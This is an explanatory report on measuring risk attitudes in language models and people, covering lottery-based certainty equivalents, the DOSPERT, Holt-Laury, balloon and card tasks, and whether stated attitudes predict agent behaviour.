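# Do language models' stated risk attitudes predict how they act as agents?

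## What is a risk attitude, and how can one be measured in a language model?

A risk attitude is how much average payoff a decision-maker will give up to avoid uncertainty, or to seek it. Economists and psychologists have long measured risk attitudes in people, using questionnaires, menus of gambles and small computer games. Researchers now use the same instruments on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They do so largely because companies and individuals let these models work as agents, which write code, move files or spend a budget over many steps, often with nobody watching each one. Some of those steps are gambles. An agent that deletes a folder without first making a backup, for example, takes a risk on behalf of the folder's owner. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, argue that an agent serves its users best when its attitude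 to risk fits their goals, and that it can fail them by being too cautious as well as too bold.

### Expected value, certainty equivalent and risk premium

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. (Tokens here are counters in a game, not the fragments of words that a language model processes.)

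The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds as good as the gamble. For a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average payoff, it is 10. It is lower for a risk-averse chooser and higher for a risk-seeking one.

Economists usually model the difference with a utility function, which assigns each payoff a number for how much it is worth to the chooser. The chooser then picks the option with the highest average utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff. The gamble has an average utility of 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0, or about 2.24, and the sure amount with the same utility is 5 tokens. So this chooser's certainty equivalent is 5, half the expected value. The square-root curve flattens as it rises, so the second ten tokens add less utility than the first ten. If utility is instead the square of the payoff, the curve steepens and the certainty equivalent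 is about 14.1, which is above the expected value.

In this report, the risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, so a positive premium means risk aversion and a negative one means risk seeking. The square-root chooser has a premium of 5 and the squaring chooser has one of about −4.1. Raw premiums grow with the stakes, so Mikaelson and colleagues divide theirs by the spread of the gamble. If the spread is the distance between the two outcomes, the square-root chooser scores 5/20, or 0.25, and would score the same on a gamble for 2,000 tokens.

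A model's certainty equivalent can't be observed directly, so Mikaelson and colleagues estimate it from the model's choices. They offer this same gamble against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, put each of the eleven choices to the model 50 times, and estimate the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure thing. This method can only locate certainty equivalents within that range. The square-root chooser's would be 5 tokens, the lowest amount offered. A more cautious chooser would take the sure amount every time, which would show only that its certainty equivalent is below 5 tokens.

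The number itself is also ambiguous. A chooser might accept 5 sure tokens because it dislikes uncertainty, or because it has little use for more than a few tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues recognise that these reasons differ but do not try to separate them, though they point out that maximising the expected number of tokens is strong evidence of risk neutrality. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, Blais and Weber (2006) draw a related distinction between "risk attitude" in expected-utility theory, where it is only a label for the curvature of the utility function, and in ordinary usage, where it is a character trait that a person carries from one situation to the next. Using a questionnaire to predict how an agent will act relies on the second meaning.

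### Four kinds of measure

The studies of language models measure risk attitudes in four ways. The hypothetical examples below apply all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download.

| Measure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The model answers questions about its own dispositions or intentions, usually on a rating scale | "From 1 to 7, how likely would you be to take a sky-diving class?" |
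| Hypothetical choice | The model picks between described options, and the choice has no effect on anything that follows | A 50% chance of 20 tokens, or 8 tokens for certain? |
| Laboratory risk task | The model plays a short game in which pressing on raises both the gain and the chance of loss | Turn over cards for points, knowing that a few of them carry a large penalty |
| Agent run | The model observes, acts and meets the consequences of its earlier actions over a sequence of steps | Run a simulated shop for sixty days, deciding each day how much cash to tie up in stock |

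The self-report and the card game are real examples from *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, in which Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave this model and three others of similar size two questionnaires and two laboratory tasks. They calculated their results from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the results don't depend on which reply happened to be sampled.

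The methods towards the bottom of the table take far more work. A thirty-item questionnaire takes thirty short answers, and the ladder of sure amounts takes 550. A single agent run may need hundreds of calls to the model, a simulated or real environment, and someone to judge afterwards which actions were risky. It yields only one observation, and the losses that matter most may be too rare to appear in it or too serious to risk in a test. This makes a substitute attractive. As Kocielnik and colleagues describe the practice, a developer asks the model how it would act and treats the answer as a prediction. Developers also use dispositions to control behaviour, because an instruction such as "be risk-averse" is easier to write and check than a separate policy for every task. Both uses assume that a single disposition underlies the model's self-reports and its actions. Using choices between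 gambles to predict how agents will act requires a similar assumption, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their lottery results are not guaranteed to carry over to agents.

### The main instruments

Most of the research borrows from four instruments designed for people.

The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, is a self-report questionnaire. Blais and Weber's revised version has 30 items, six in each of five domains: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each thing, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The items include investing 10% of one's annual income in a new business venture and disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue. Ratings are added up within each domain, so each domain score runs from 6 to 42, and a higher score means more risk-taking. The domains are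 scored separately because people who take risks in one often avoid them in another. On a companion scale, respondents rate how risky each activity seems, which helps to distinguish someone who sees more danger in sky-diving from someone who minds the danger more. Respondents are told to suppose that they are in the situation described, since few will have faced all 30. A language model has no income and cannot sky-dive, so almost every item is hypothetical for it.

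Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, devised a price list that infers a person's risk attitude from ten decisions between a safer lottery, A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first decision, the higher prize in each lottery has a probability of one in ten. The probability rises by a tenth with each decision, until the higher prize is certain in the tenth. A has the higher expected value in the first four decisions (in the fourth, $1.76 against $1.60), and B has it in the other six. A risk-neutral chooser therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. The square-root chooser from the earlier example picks A six times. The number of safe choices corresponds to a range for *r* in the utility function *x*^(1−*r*). Four safe choices imply an *r* between −0.15 and 0.15, and six imply one between 0.41 and 0.68. The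 tenth decision also tests comprehension, because anyone who picks A there is choosing a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85.

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, described in *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020), the player pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary bank. The player can collect the money at any time, but loses the money for that balloon if it bursts. For the blue balloons in the original version, the chance of bursting is 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second if the balloon has survived, and so on. The chance of surviving *k* pumps is therefore (128 − *k*)/128, and a plan to stop after *k* pumps earns 5*k*(128 − *k*)/128 cents on average. That average peaks at $1.60 with 64 pumps. A player who always stops at 32 earns 40 cents less per balloon on average, but bursts one balloon in four instead of one in two.

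The original instructions do not tell players the odds of a burst, so the number of pumps is not a clean measure of risk attitude. Early on, a low number may reflect caution or a wrong guess about when balloons burst, and later numbers depend on how well the player has learned. De Groot lists other problems. Up to the 64th pump, each extra pump raises both the risk and the expected payoff, so a player who pumps many times may like risk or may just want the money. Bursts also hide how far the player meant to go. The usual score averages only the pumps on balloons that did not burst, which understates how much risk the boldest players take, because their balloons burst most often.

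The Columbia Card Task avoids the first of these problems because players are told the odds. They turn over face-down cards, knowing how many are losing cards, how many points each winning card adds and how many a losing card takes away. Suppose there are 32 cards, including one losing card. The losing card takes away 250 points and ends the round, while each of the others adds 10. Turning another card gains points on average as long as more than 26 remain, so a risk-neutral player turns six, and the seventh breaks even. A player who understands the rules and stops after two is giving up expected points for safety.

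### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. Fiebig and Yoo (2019), in *Econometrics of stated preferences*, define stated preference data as what people say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation. Revealed preference data record the choices people make in actual markets. In the simplest case, if someone takes X when Y was also on offer, economists infer that X was at least as good as Y for that person.

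Under this division, a hypothetical choice counts as a stated preference. Harrison (2024), in *Real choices and hypothetical choices*, contrasts the preferences inferred from hypothetical choices with those "revealed" by real ones. But a hypothetical choice lies between a questionnaire answer and a real choice. The chooser picks an option, as it would in a market, and the experimenter infers the attitude from that choice instead of asking the chooser to describe itself, but the choice has no consequences. Holt and Laury made the choices real by drawing one of the ten decisions at random and paying out the result in cash, and their subjects became much more cautious over large prizes. Economists call the error that comes from collecting choices in a hypothetical setting hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, treat it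 as part of the wider question of external validity, which is whether results hold outside the study that produced them.

An experimenter has no obvious way to make the money in a gamble real for a language model, because a model has no bank account. The experimenter can instead let each choice change the situation the model faces next. This happens by definition in an agent run, but not in a one-off gamble posed in a prompt.

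The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret what someone says they prefer. The statement can count as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour, like reaching for an apple. The second interpretation can be applied to a language model without deciding whether it has a mind. Even philosophers who deny that machines have preferences as mental states accept that a machine's behaviour can follow the same pattern as choice. Whether one piece of behaviour, such as a stated risk attitude, predicts another is an empirical question.

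### Reliability and validity

To predict behavior, a measure of risk attitude must be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated or reworded. Mikaelson and colleagues measure test-retest reliability by running the same prompt many times and seeing how much the certainty equivalent changes. They measure parallel-forms reliability by changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or whether a probability is written as "50% chance" or "5 in 10 times".

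A model that answers 4 to every DOSPERT item is perfectly reliable, but its answers are uninformative, so a measure also needs validity. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing, such as the card task and the balloon task. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a later behaviour of interest. Lejuez and colleagues looked for evidence of both when they introduced the balloon task in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). They compared people's pumping with their scores on scales of impulsivity and sensation seeking, and with the risky habits they reported in daily life. The second comparison is closer to prediction, although the habits were self-reported. For language models, the behaviour of interest is how the model acts in an agent run, and two quick measures can agree closely without either one forecasting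 it.

### Correlation between models and within a model

A questionnaire can correlate with behaviour between models or within a single model. In a between-model correlation, models that score higher on one measure also score higher on the other. In a within-model correlation, one model's scores on the two measures move together as its settings or prompt vary, for instance when a persona prompt gives it a cautious or a bold character.

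The figures in this table are invented. Each cell gives a questionnaire score from 1 to 7, followed by the number of cards turned in a card task.

| Model | Cautious persona | No persona | Bold persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 2, 8 | 3, 5 | 2, 6 |
| B | 3, 11 | 4, 14 | 5, 11 | 4, 12 |
| C | 5, 19 | 6, 16 | 7, 19 | 6, 18 |
| | | | | |
| D | 1, 10 | 2, 12 | 3, 14 | 2, 12 |
| E | 3, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 8 | 4, 6 |
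| F | 5, 10 | 6, 12 | 7, 14 | 6, 12 |

Across models A, B and C, the average questionnaire score and the average number of cards turned have a correlation of 1. Within each of these models, changing the persona shifts the questionnaire score, but the number of cards turned has zero correlation with that score. Models D, E and F each turn two more cards for every extra point on the questionnaire, so their within-model correlation is 1. Their between-model correlation is zero, and D and F turn the same number of cards on average despite average scores of 2 and 6.

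A study that pools all its data can blur the difference between a relationship across models and one within each model. Pooling the nine pairs for A, B and C gives a correlation of 0.86, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that changing a model's answers will change its conduct. For D, E and F the pooled correlation is only 0.22, even though the relationship within each model is perfect.

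Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A company choosing among several models for a cautious job needs the between-model correlation, and the questionnaire would work well for choosing among A, B and C. A developer who rewrites the prompt of a model already in use, and sees its questionnaire answers become more careful, needs the within-model correlation. With model A, those answers would mislead the developer, because the model turns the same five cards under the cautious and the bold persona.

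## Do people's stated risk attitudes predict what they do?

The largest studies suggest that people's stated risk attitudes predict their behaviour only weakly. People who say they like taking risks are somewhat more likely to smoke, own shares or work for themselves. But their answers barely predict how they will play a balloon or card game, and how they play one game does little to predict how they play another. These results provide a benchmark for language models. A questionnaire that correlated at 0.2 with a model's behaviour would be a poor forecasting tool, but it would do at least as well as most questionnaires do with people.

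Nearly all the human figures compare one person with another, so their counterpart is the between-model correlation, not the within-model one.

### How well the measures agree

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were propensity measures, which ask how willing someone is to take risks, or how impulsive or thrill-seeking they are. Eight were frequency measures, which ask how much someone drinks, smokes, gambles and so on. The other nine were behavioural measures, taken from eight tasks that included the balloon task, the card task and a price list of lotteries. Seven of the eight tasks paid real money.

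Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same three categories in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which pooled 358 measures from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents in all. The table gives the average figures from both studies.

| | 39 measures, 1,507 people | 358 measures, 579,114 people |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of propensity measures | 0.68 | 0.61 |
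| Stability of frequency measures | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stability of behavioural measures | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correlation among propensity measures | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Correlation among frequency measures | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Correlation among behavioural measures | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Propensity with behavioural | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency with behavioural | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

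The two sets of stability figures measure slightly different things. Frey and colleagues retested 109 people after six months and correlated their scores from the two tests. Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model to retest correlations over many different intervals to estimate how much of the difference between people's scores is not random error.

Propensity and behavioural measures are barely correlated in either dataset. At a correlation of 0.06, one measure accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The behavioural measures are also only weakly correlated with each other. Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each measure, then averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural measures, these averages clustered almost as tightly as they would have if every ranking had been random.

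In Frey and colleagues' data, the behavioural tasks predicted how often people did things like drink and gamble less well than the questionnaires did, with an average correlation of 0.03 against 0.13. This is surprising because the tasks record real choices, mostly for real money. Part of the questionnaires' advantage may arise because the frequency measures are also self-reports, so someone who likes to seem daring can exaggerate on both. But Frey and colleagues point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which acquaintances described the person instead. Those descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports and at about 0.1 with behavioural tasks.

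The questionnaires also seem to measure a common trait. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor, which they call R, much as psychologists extract general intelligence from scores on different mental tests. The factors in their model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R had a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, higher than that of almost any single measure. But it explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. When the researchers applied a stricter rule for including measures in the model, 13 qualified, and none of them was behavioural.

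*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) cites conventional minimum correlations of 0.5 between measures of the same thing and 0.8 between a measure and its own retest. All the averages in the table fall below these thresholds. The paper also describes how Grüner and colleagues compared three measures: Holt and Laury's price list, a choice among several gambles, and a one-line question about willingness to take risks. Any two of these classified only about 55% of people the same way, as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

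The correlations behind the meta-analysis's averages varied widely, from about −0.2 to 0.8 for particular pairings of category and area of life. They were generally highest when two measures shared both the category and the area. The reliability of frequency questions also varied by subject, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical conduct. The behavioural measures cover few areas, nearly all financial, and include hypothetical gambles as well as paid ones.

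### The case for asking people directly

Some of the best evidence that stated risk attitudes predict behaviour concerns a single survey question. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed a German survey that asks people whether they are generally "fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them. About 22,000 adults answered in 2004, on a scale from 0 (not at all willing to take risks) to 10 (very willing).

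To see whether the answers relate to choices with money at stake, Dohmen and colleagues asked a separate sample of 450 adults the same question in their homes. More than 20 minutes and 85 questions later, each person made 20 choices between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid €300 or nothing with equal probability, and the sure amount rose from zero to €190 in steps of €10. Each person had a one-in-seven chance of being paid the outcome of one of their choices, selected at random.

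The lottery's expected value is €150, and 78% of the participants preferred a sure amount below that. People who had rated themselves as more willing to take risks held out for a larger sure amount before switching, about €6 more for each extra point on the scale. This relationship was highly significant but weak. The spread of the answers and the spread of switching points around the fitted line imply a correlation of about 0.23, which leaves around 95% of the variation in switching points unexplained. So people's answers can separate the bold from the cautious on average, but they are a poor guide to what any one person will choose.

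Dohmen and colleagues then compared how well the general question and five questions about particular areas of life predicted four behaviours that people reported in the large survey. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each behaviour was when an answer was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for gender, age, height, parents' education, income, wealth and debt.

| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Question about the same area |
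|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns shares | 34.1% | +2.9 | +11.7 (financial matters) |
| Takes part in sport | 66.2% | +6.1 | +14.3 (sports and leisure) |
| Is self-employed | 8.4% | +2.4 | +3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29.4% | +3.7 | +6.0 (health) |

Answers to the general question predicted all four behaviours, but answers to the question about the matching area predicted each one better. A question about a different area could fail to predict a behaviour at all. Willingness to take financial risks, for example, had no relationship with smoking. The survey also asked people how much of a hypothetical €100,000 they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve. Their answers predicted whether they owned shares, but not whether they smoked or were self-employed.

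These are associations between an attitude and a behaviour reported in the same survey, and they are easier to find than attitudes that predict later behaviour. A smoker may say they are willing to take health risks because they know they smoke. Frey and colleagues suggest that this kind of recall makes self-reports stable and consistent with one another, since people answer by remembering typical episodes from their own lives. It isn't obvious that a language model has comparable memories to draw on.

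### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk*, found less reason for confidence. They assigned each of 1,122 Dutch adults to one of five measures. One was Dohmen and colleagues' general question and its financial version. The other four were sets of paid choices between gambles, including Holt and Laury's price list.

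Every participant also made three financial decisions in the experiment: how to divide €100 among three projects, how much insurance to buy against losing €10, and which of three mortgages to take. Most of the measures predicted the investment and mortgage decisions, but only the price list predicted the insurance decision. The worst predictor was the most elaborate measure, which used two lists of 14 choices designed to capture how people weigh probabilities as well as how they value payoffs.

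Charness and colleagues tested whether the measures predicted six behaviours outside the experiment: savings, risky investments, investment property, financial insurance, the deductible on health insurance, and self-employment. No measure was a significant predictor in any of their 36 regressions.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Between 203 and 250 people took each measure, and only 4.2% of the whole sample were self-employed, which is roughly ten people per group. Dohmen and colleagues found a difference in self-employment of 2.4 percentage points in a sample of almost 10,000 people, and a group of 250 would probably miss an effect of that size. Charness and colleagues also reduced answers on the 0-to-10 scale to whether they were above 5, which discards information. When they pooled the four gamble-based measures, the effects were still small, and confirming them would have taken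 between 1,763 and 142,857 people, depending on the behaviour. The study is good evidence against a strong relationship between the measures and these financial behaviours, but it can't rule out one as weak as Dohmen and colleagues found.

Findings on the DOSPERT questionnaire also conflict. Charness and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Tynan in which DOSPERT scores generally correlated weakly with laboratory tasks, and did not correlate with the risky behaviour people reported in their own lives, except for heavy drinking and gambling. However, *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* (Zhang and Palma, 2022) cites studies that found significant correlations with real-world risk-taking in various areas.

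Such failures may occur because people have different attitudes to different kinds of risk. Weber and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2002 with the original version of DOSPERT. Dohmen and colleagues' data suggest a milder version, in which people have a general attitude to risk but much still depends on the area. Willingness to take risks in one area correlated at around 0.5 with willingness in another, and a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation in answers to their six questions.

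Differences between areas of life can't fully explain why measures of risk attitude often fail to predict behaviour, however. The gambles and real behaviours that Charness and colleagues studied mostly involved money, yet the question about financial risk predicted people's financial behaviour no better than the general question did. They also cite two studies that tried to explain disagreement between gambling tasks by such differences. One concluded that they might be the reason, and the other found no support for this.

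### Real and imaginary stakes

Economists often distrust questionnaires because respondents have nothing at stake. The same objection applies to hypothetical gambles, and Holt and Laury tested it by multiplying every prize in their price list by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safer lottery pays $180 or $144, and the riskier one pays $346.50 or $9. Someone who picks the safer lottery in the sixth decision gives up about 50 cents of expected value at the original scale and about $46 at the largest.

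People were cautious when large prizes were real, but when the prizes were imaginary they chose much as they had for a few dollars. Because of this hypothetical bias, choices about imaginary prizes understated how careful people would be with several hundred real dollars at stake.

The result also shows that hypothetical choices can make a measure of risk aversion look more reliable than it is. Under the utility function *x*^(1−*r*), multiplying all the prizes by the same number, such as 90, changes the average utility of both lotteries in the same proportion, so a person's choices should stay the same. They stayed roughly the same when the prizes were imaginary, but not when they were real. A researcher who had only the imaginary choices would have estimated a stable *r* and had no sign that it was wrong for large sums. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that hypothetical questions can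 inform predictions about high-stakes decisions, and *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* cites Holt and Laury's result as evidence against that claim.

In the original experiment, most of Holt and Laury's subjects chose first for small real prizes, then large imaginary ones, then large real ones, and finally small real ones again. Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that the large real prizes always came after the other two, and found that starting with small prizes magnifies the effect of large ones. Holt and Laury accepted that their design had not separated the effect of task order from the effect of prize size. This makes the size of the increase in caution less certain than its direction.

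Paying people does not by itself produce a good measure. Most of Frey and colleagues' tasks paid money, and those tasks agreed with each other the least. The researchers suggest that the usual payments may be too small to engage people, but they also note that the questionnaires, which paid nothing, agreed with each other better.

### Allowing for measurement error

Some of the disagreement between measures is down to chance. People get tired, lose attention or feel unsure, and would score differently on another day. Random variation of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, by an amount that depends on how reliable the two measures are:

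observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a laboratory task 0.4. Even if they measured the same thing, they would correlate at only about 0.566, the square root of 0.8 × 0.4. An observed correlation of 0.15 then implies a true correlation of 0.15/0.566, or about 0.27.

Frey and colleagues corrected all their correlations in this way. The correlations rose substantially, but the behavioural measures were still clearly separate from the other two groups. A rough correction using their averages divides 0.06, the correlation between propensity and behavioural measures, by √(0.68 × 0.46), which gives about 0.11. The same calculation with the meta-analysis, taking the observed correlation to be 0.1, gives about 0.26. Without noise, the relationship might therefore be around twice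 as strong as the observed one, but still weak.

Estimates of how well the behavioural measures agree with each other depend heavily on the study used. Frey and colleagues' averages imply a true correlation of 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17. The meta-analysis's averages imply 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, which would mean that the tasks measure nearly the same thing and their results differ mostly by chance. Neither figure deserves much trust, because averages hide large differences between individual tasks. Correction greatly inflated some of Frey and colleagues' own correlations, and they follow earlier advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7. By that rule, the 0.27 in the worked example also deserves little trust.

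Bagaïni and colleagues examined what predicts how strongly two measures correlate. Whether the measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2% of the variation in correlations, and whether they belonged to the same category explained 7.5%. Reliability explained less than 1%. This method could miss noise that weakens every correlation about equally. But reliability varied greatly across measures, so if noise were the main problem, the more reliable pairs should have correlated noticeably more strongly.

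The formula also corrects only for random error. If a task favours people who are good at arithmetic, they will do well both times they take it, and their advantage will count as reliability. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found signs of this contamination in two large datasets. In self-reports, people with better numeracy and working memory were consistently a little more tolerant of risk. In behavioural measures, the relationship with these abilities averaged zero but varied widely from task to task, partly because of how each task presented its options.

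Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating a measure and averaging the results, which is safer than correcting for noise afterwards. If the errors are independent, the average of four attempts at a task with a reliability of 0.4 has a reliability of about 0.73. Averaging does not reduce errors that are the same in every attempt.

### Noise, several attitudes or no single trait?

Researchers still disagree about why the measures diverge. If the behavioural tasks are just noisy, combining several of them should reveal a stable attitude. Frey and colleagues' model partly tests this, because one of its factors captured what several lottery tasks had in common. Combining the lotteries did not make the scores much more stable over six months, although combining questionnaires into R did. Noise is clearly part of the problem, but it probably doesn't explain all of the divergence, given this result and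 the gap that remains after correction.

The second possibility is that people have several distinct risk attitudes. This fits the success of Dohmen and colleagues' matched questions, and the finding that measures agree better when they concern the same area of life. Bagaïni and colleagues consider a related idea, that propensity measures capture attitudes while frequency and behavioural measures capture behaviour. The disagreement would then be an example of the gap between intention and action, which psychologists study with models such as the Theory of Planned Behavior. But Bagaïni and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, because frequency and behavioural measures both aim to capture behaviour and hardly agree with each other.

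A more radical view is that people often have no settled attitude to measure. They work out what they prefer when they face a choice, and the wording, the layout and whatever comes to mind affect the result. On this view, the same person would use different strategies for a balloon that might burst and a table of probabilities. Zhang and Palma's study of the pandemic shows how much can depend on the task. They compared Americans who took part shortly before the government declared a national emergency in March 2020 with others who took part in the three weeks after. In the later group, only men were more cautious on the balloon task. Women in that group were more cautious about social risks and new experiences on two questionnaires. When people chose among six gambles, neither sex differed between the groups.

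This view also explains why Charness and colleagues' measures predicted investment decisions inside the experiment but nothing outside it, since people may approach two similar-looking tasks in a similar way. It explains R less well, because R barely changed over six months and was related to how much people said they smoked. Frey and colleagues think people have both a general risk preference and narrower ones for particular areas, and that questionnaires can detect the general one. They think the behavioural tasks mostly record how someone responds to one way of presenting a choice.

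## Are a model's choices between hypothetical gambles consistent?

Most recent language models make nearly the same choice in a simple gamble however it is worded, and they usually pick the option with the higher expected value. Their choices are less consistent when the gamble itself or its setting changes. Several models become more cautious as the sums grow or when the payoff goes to a person, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 becomes much more cautious in some realistic stories. All of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices.

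### The first lottery studies

Of the nine models that Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested in *LLM economicus?*, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo chose consistently between gambles and sure amounts. To pass, a model needed a consistent switching point. For example, a model that accepts a sure $40 in place of a gamble should also accept $50. Both models were less risk-averse than people over gains, but over losses GPT-4 was risk-averse and GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking.

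*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) asked 30 models how much of $10 they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The answers leaned towards caution, and models that labelled themselves risk-loving invested more. Because the investment gains nothing on average, anyone even slightly risk-averse should invest nothing, so the amount can't show how averse they are. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Its answers went from mostly risk-neutral to risk-averse 98% of the time.

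### How the benchmark finds a certainty equivalent

Mikaelson and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests in 2026. The basic version is the 20-token gamble described earlier, with eleven sure amounts and 50 repeats of each choice. For each sure amount *x*, the researchers calculate the share of replies that took it. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the eleven shares:

probability of taking the sure amount = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*))

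The certainty equivalent is −*a*/*b*, the amount at which this probability is one half. If a model takes 7 sure tokens in 12% of replies, 8 in 50% and 9 in 88%, then *b* is about 2, *a* is about −16, and the certainty equivalent is 8.

People usually switch gradually, as in this example. Most of the recent models switch all at once, choosing the gamble every time over one amount and never over the next. The main exceptions are Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all Chinese models.

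Models switch abruptly from the gamble to the sure amount, which limits the precision of the result. The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, and a typical recent model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10. The fitted curve then crosses one half at about 9.5, which Mikaelson and colleagues treat as perfect risk neutrality. That is reasonable, since a risk-neutral chooser can take either option when they tie at 10. But a slightly cautious model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2 would make the same choices.

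When the researchers combine results from different tasks, they also leave out results in which the model took the sure amount less often as that amount rose, or chose a plainly worse option. This is sensible because such choices don't reveal a preference, but it also removes the most erratic behaviour before they compare a model's risk attitude across tasks.

### Rewording and reordering

To test stability, Mikaelson and colleagues gave four recent models many versions of the same gamble. Some were written in legal jargon, as a drill sergeant's orders, or in the style of a crime novel. Others added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer." They also swapped the order of the two options, changed the reply format, and showed the eleven sure amounts either together or in separate sessions.

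The table gives the resulting spread in certainty equivalents, in tokens. The first row is a standard deviation, and each of the other rows is the gap between the highest and lowest values. The rows for wording and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
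| Wording and layout (37 versions) | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An added sentence (31 versions) | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the reply | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models on every row, since a higher number means less stability. The paper contradicts these figures when it describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others. Opus 5's largest spread, 1.459 tokens, is about 15% of the gamble's expected value.

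Some of this spread is justified. Some of the added sentences could reasonably change a preference, such as one about tokens converting into computing credits for the model. A few of the rewordings also changed the task by giving the model the goal of maximising its tokens. Swapping the two options, however, gives the model no such reason to choose differently.

Other studies have also found that choices depend on which options are offered and in what order. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its average return and how much that return varies. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely showed cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when two portfolios were identical or nearly so, most models favoured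 one position in the list. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Such effects are most likely to change a choice when two options are close in value, as a gamble and a sure amount are near the gamble's certainty equivalent.

### From caution to near neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The risk premium, which is positive for a risk-averse model, fell from 2.43 tokens to 0.51. The way models break ties can account for the remaining 0.51 tokens.

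The smaller models approached risk neutrality less steadily. From the GPT-4 generation to GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest models became more cautious, and their certainty equivalent fell from 8.97 tokens to 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality. Their answers also became more stable over the same period, though not at every step.

### Larger stakes

A model that is risk-neutral about 20 tokens may not be risk-neutral about millions of dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, so the smallest paid $5 or $15. The table shows approximate risk premiums as a percentage of expected value. Positive figures mean risk aversion (the paper uses the opposite sign).

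| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
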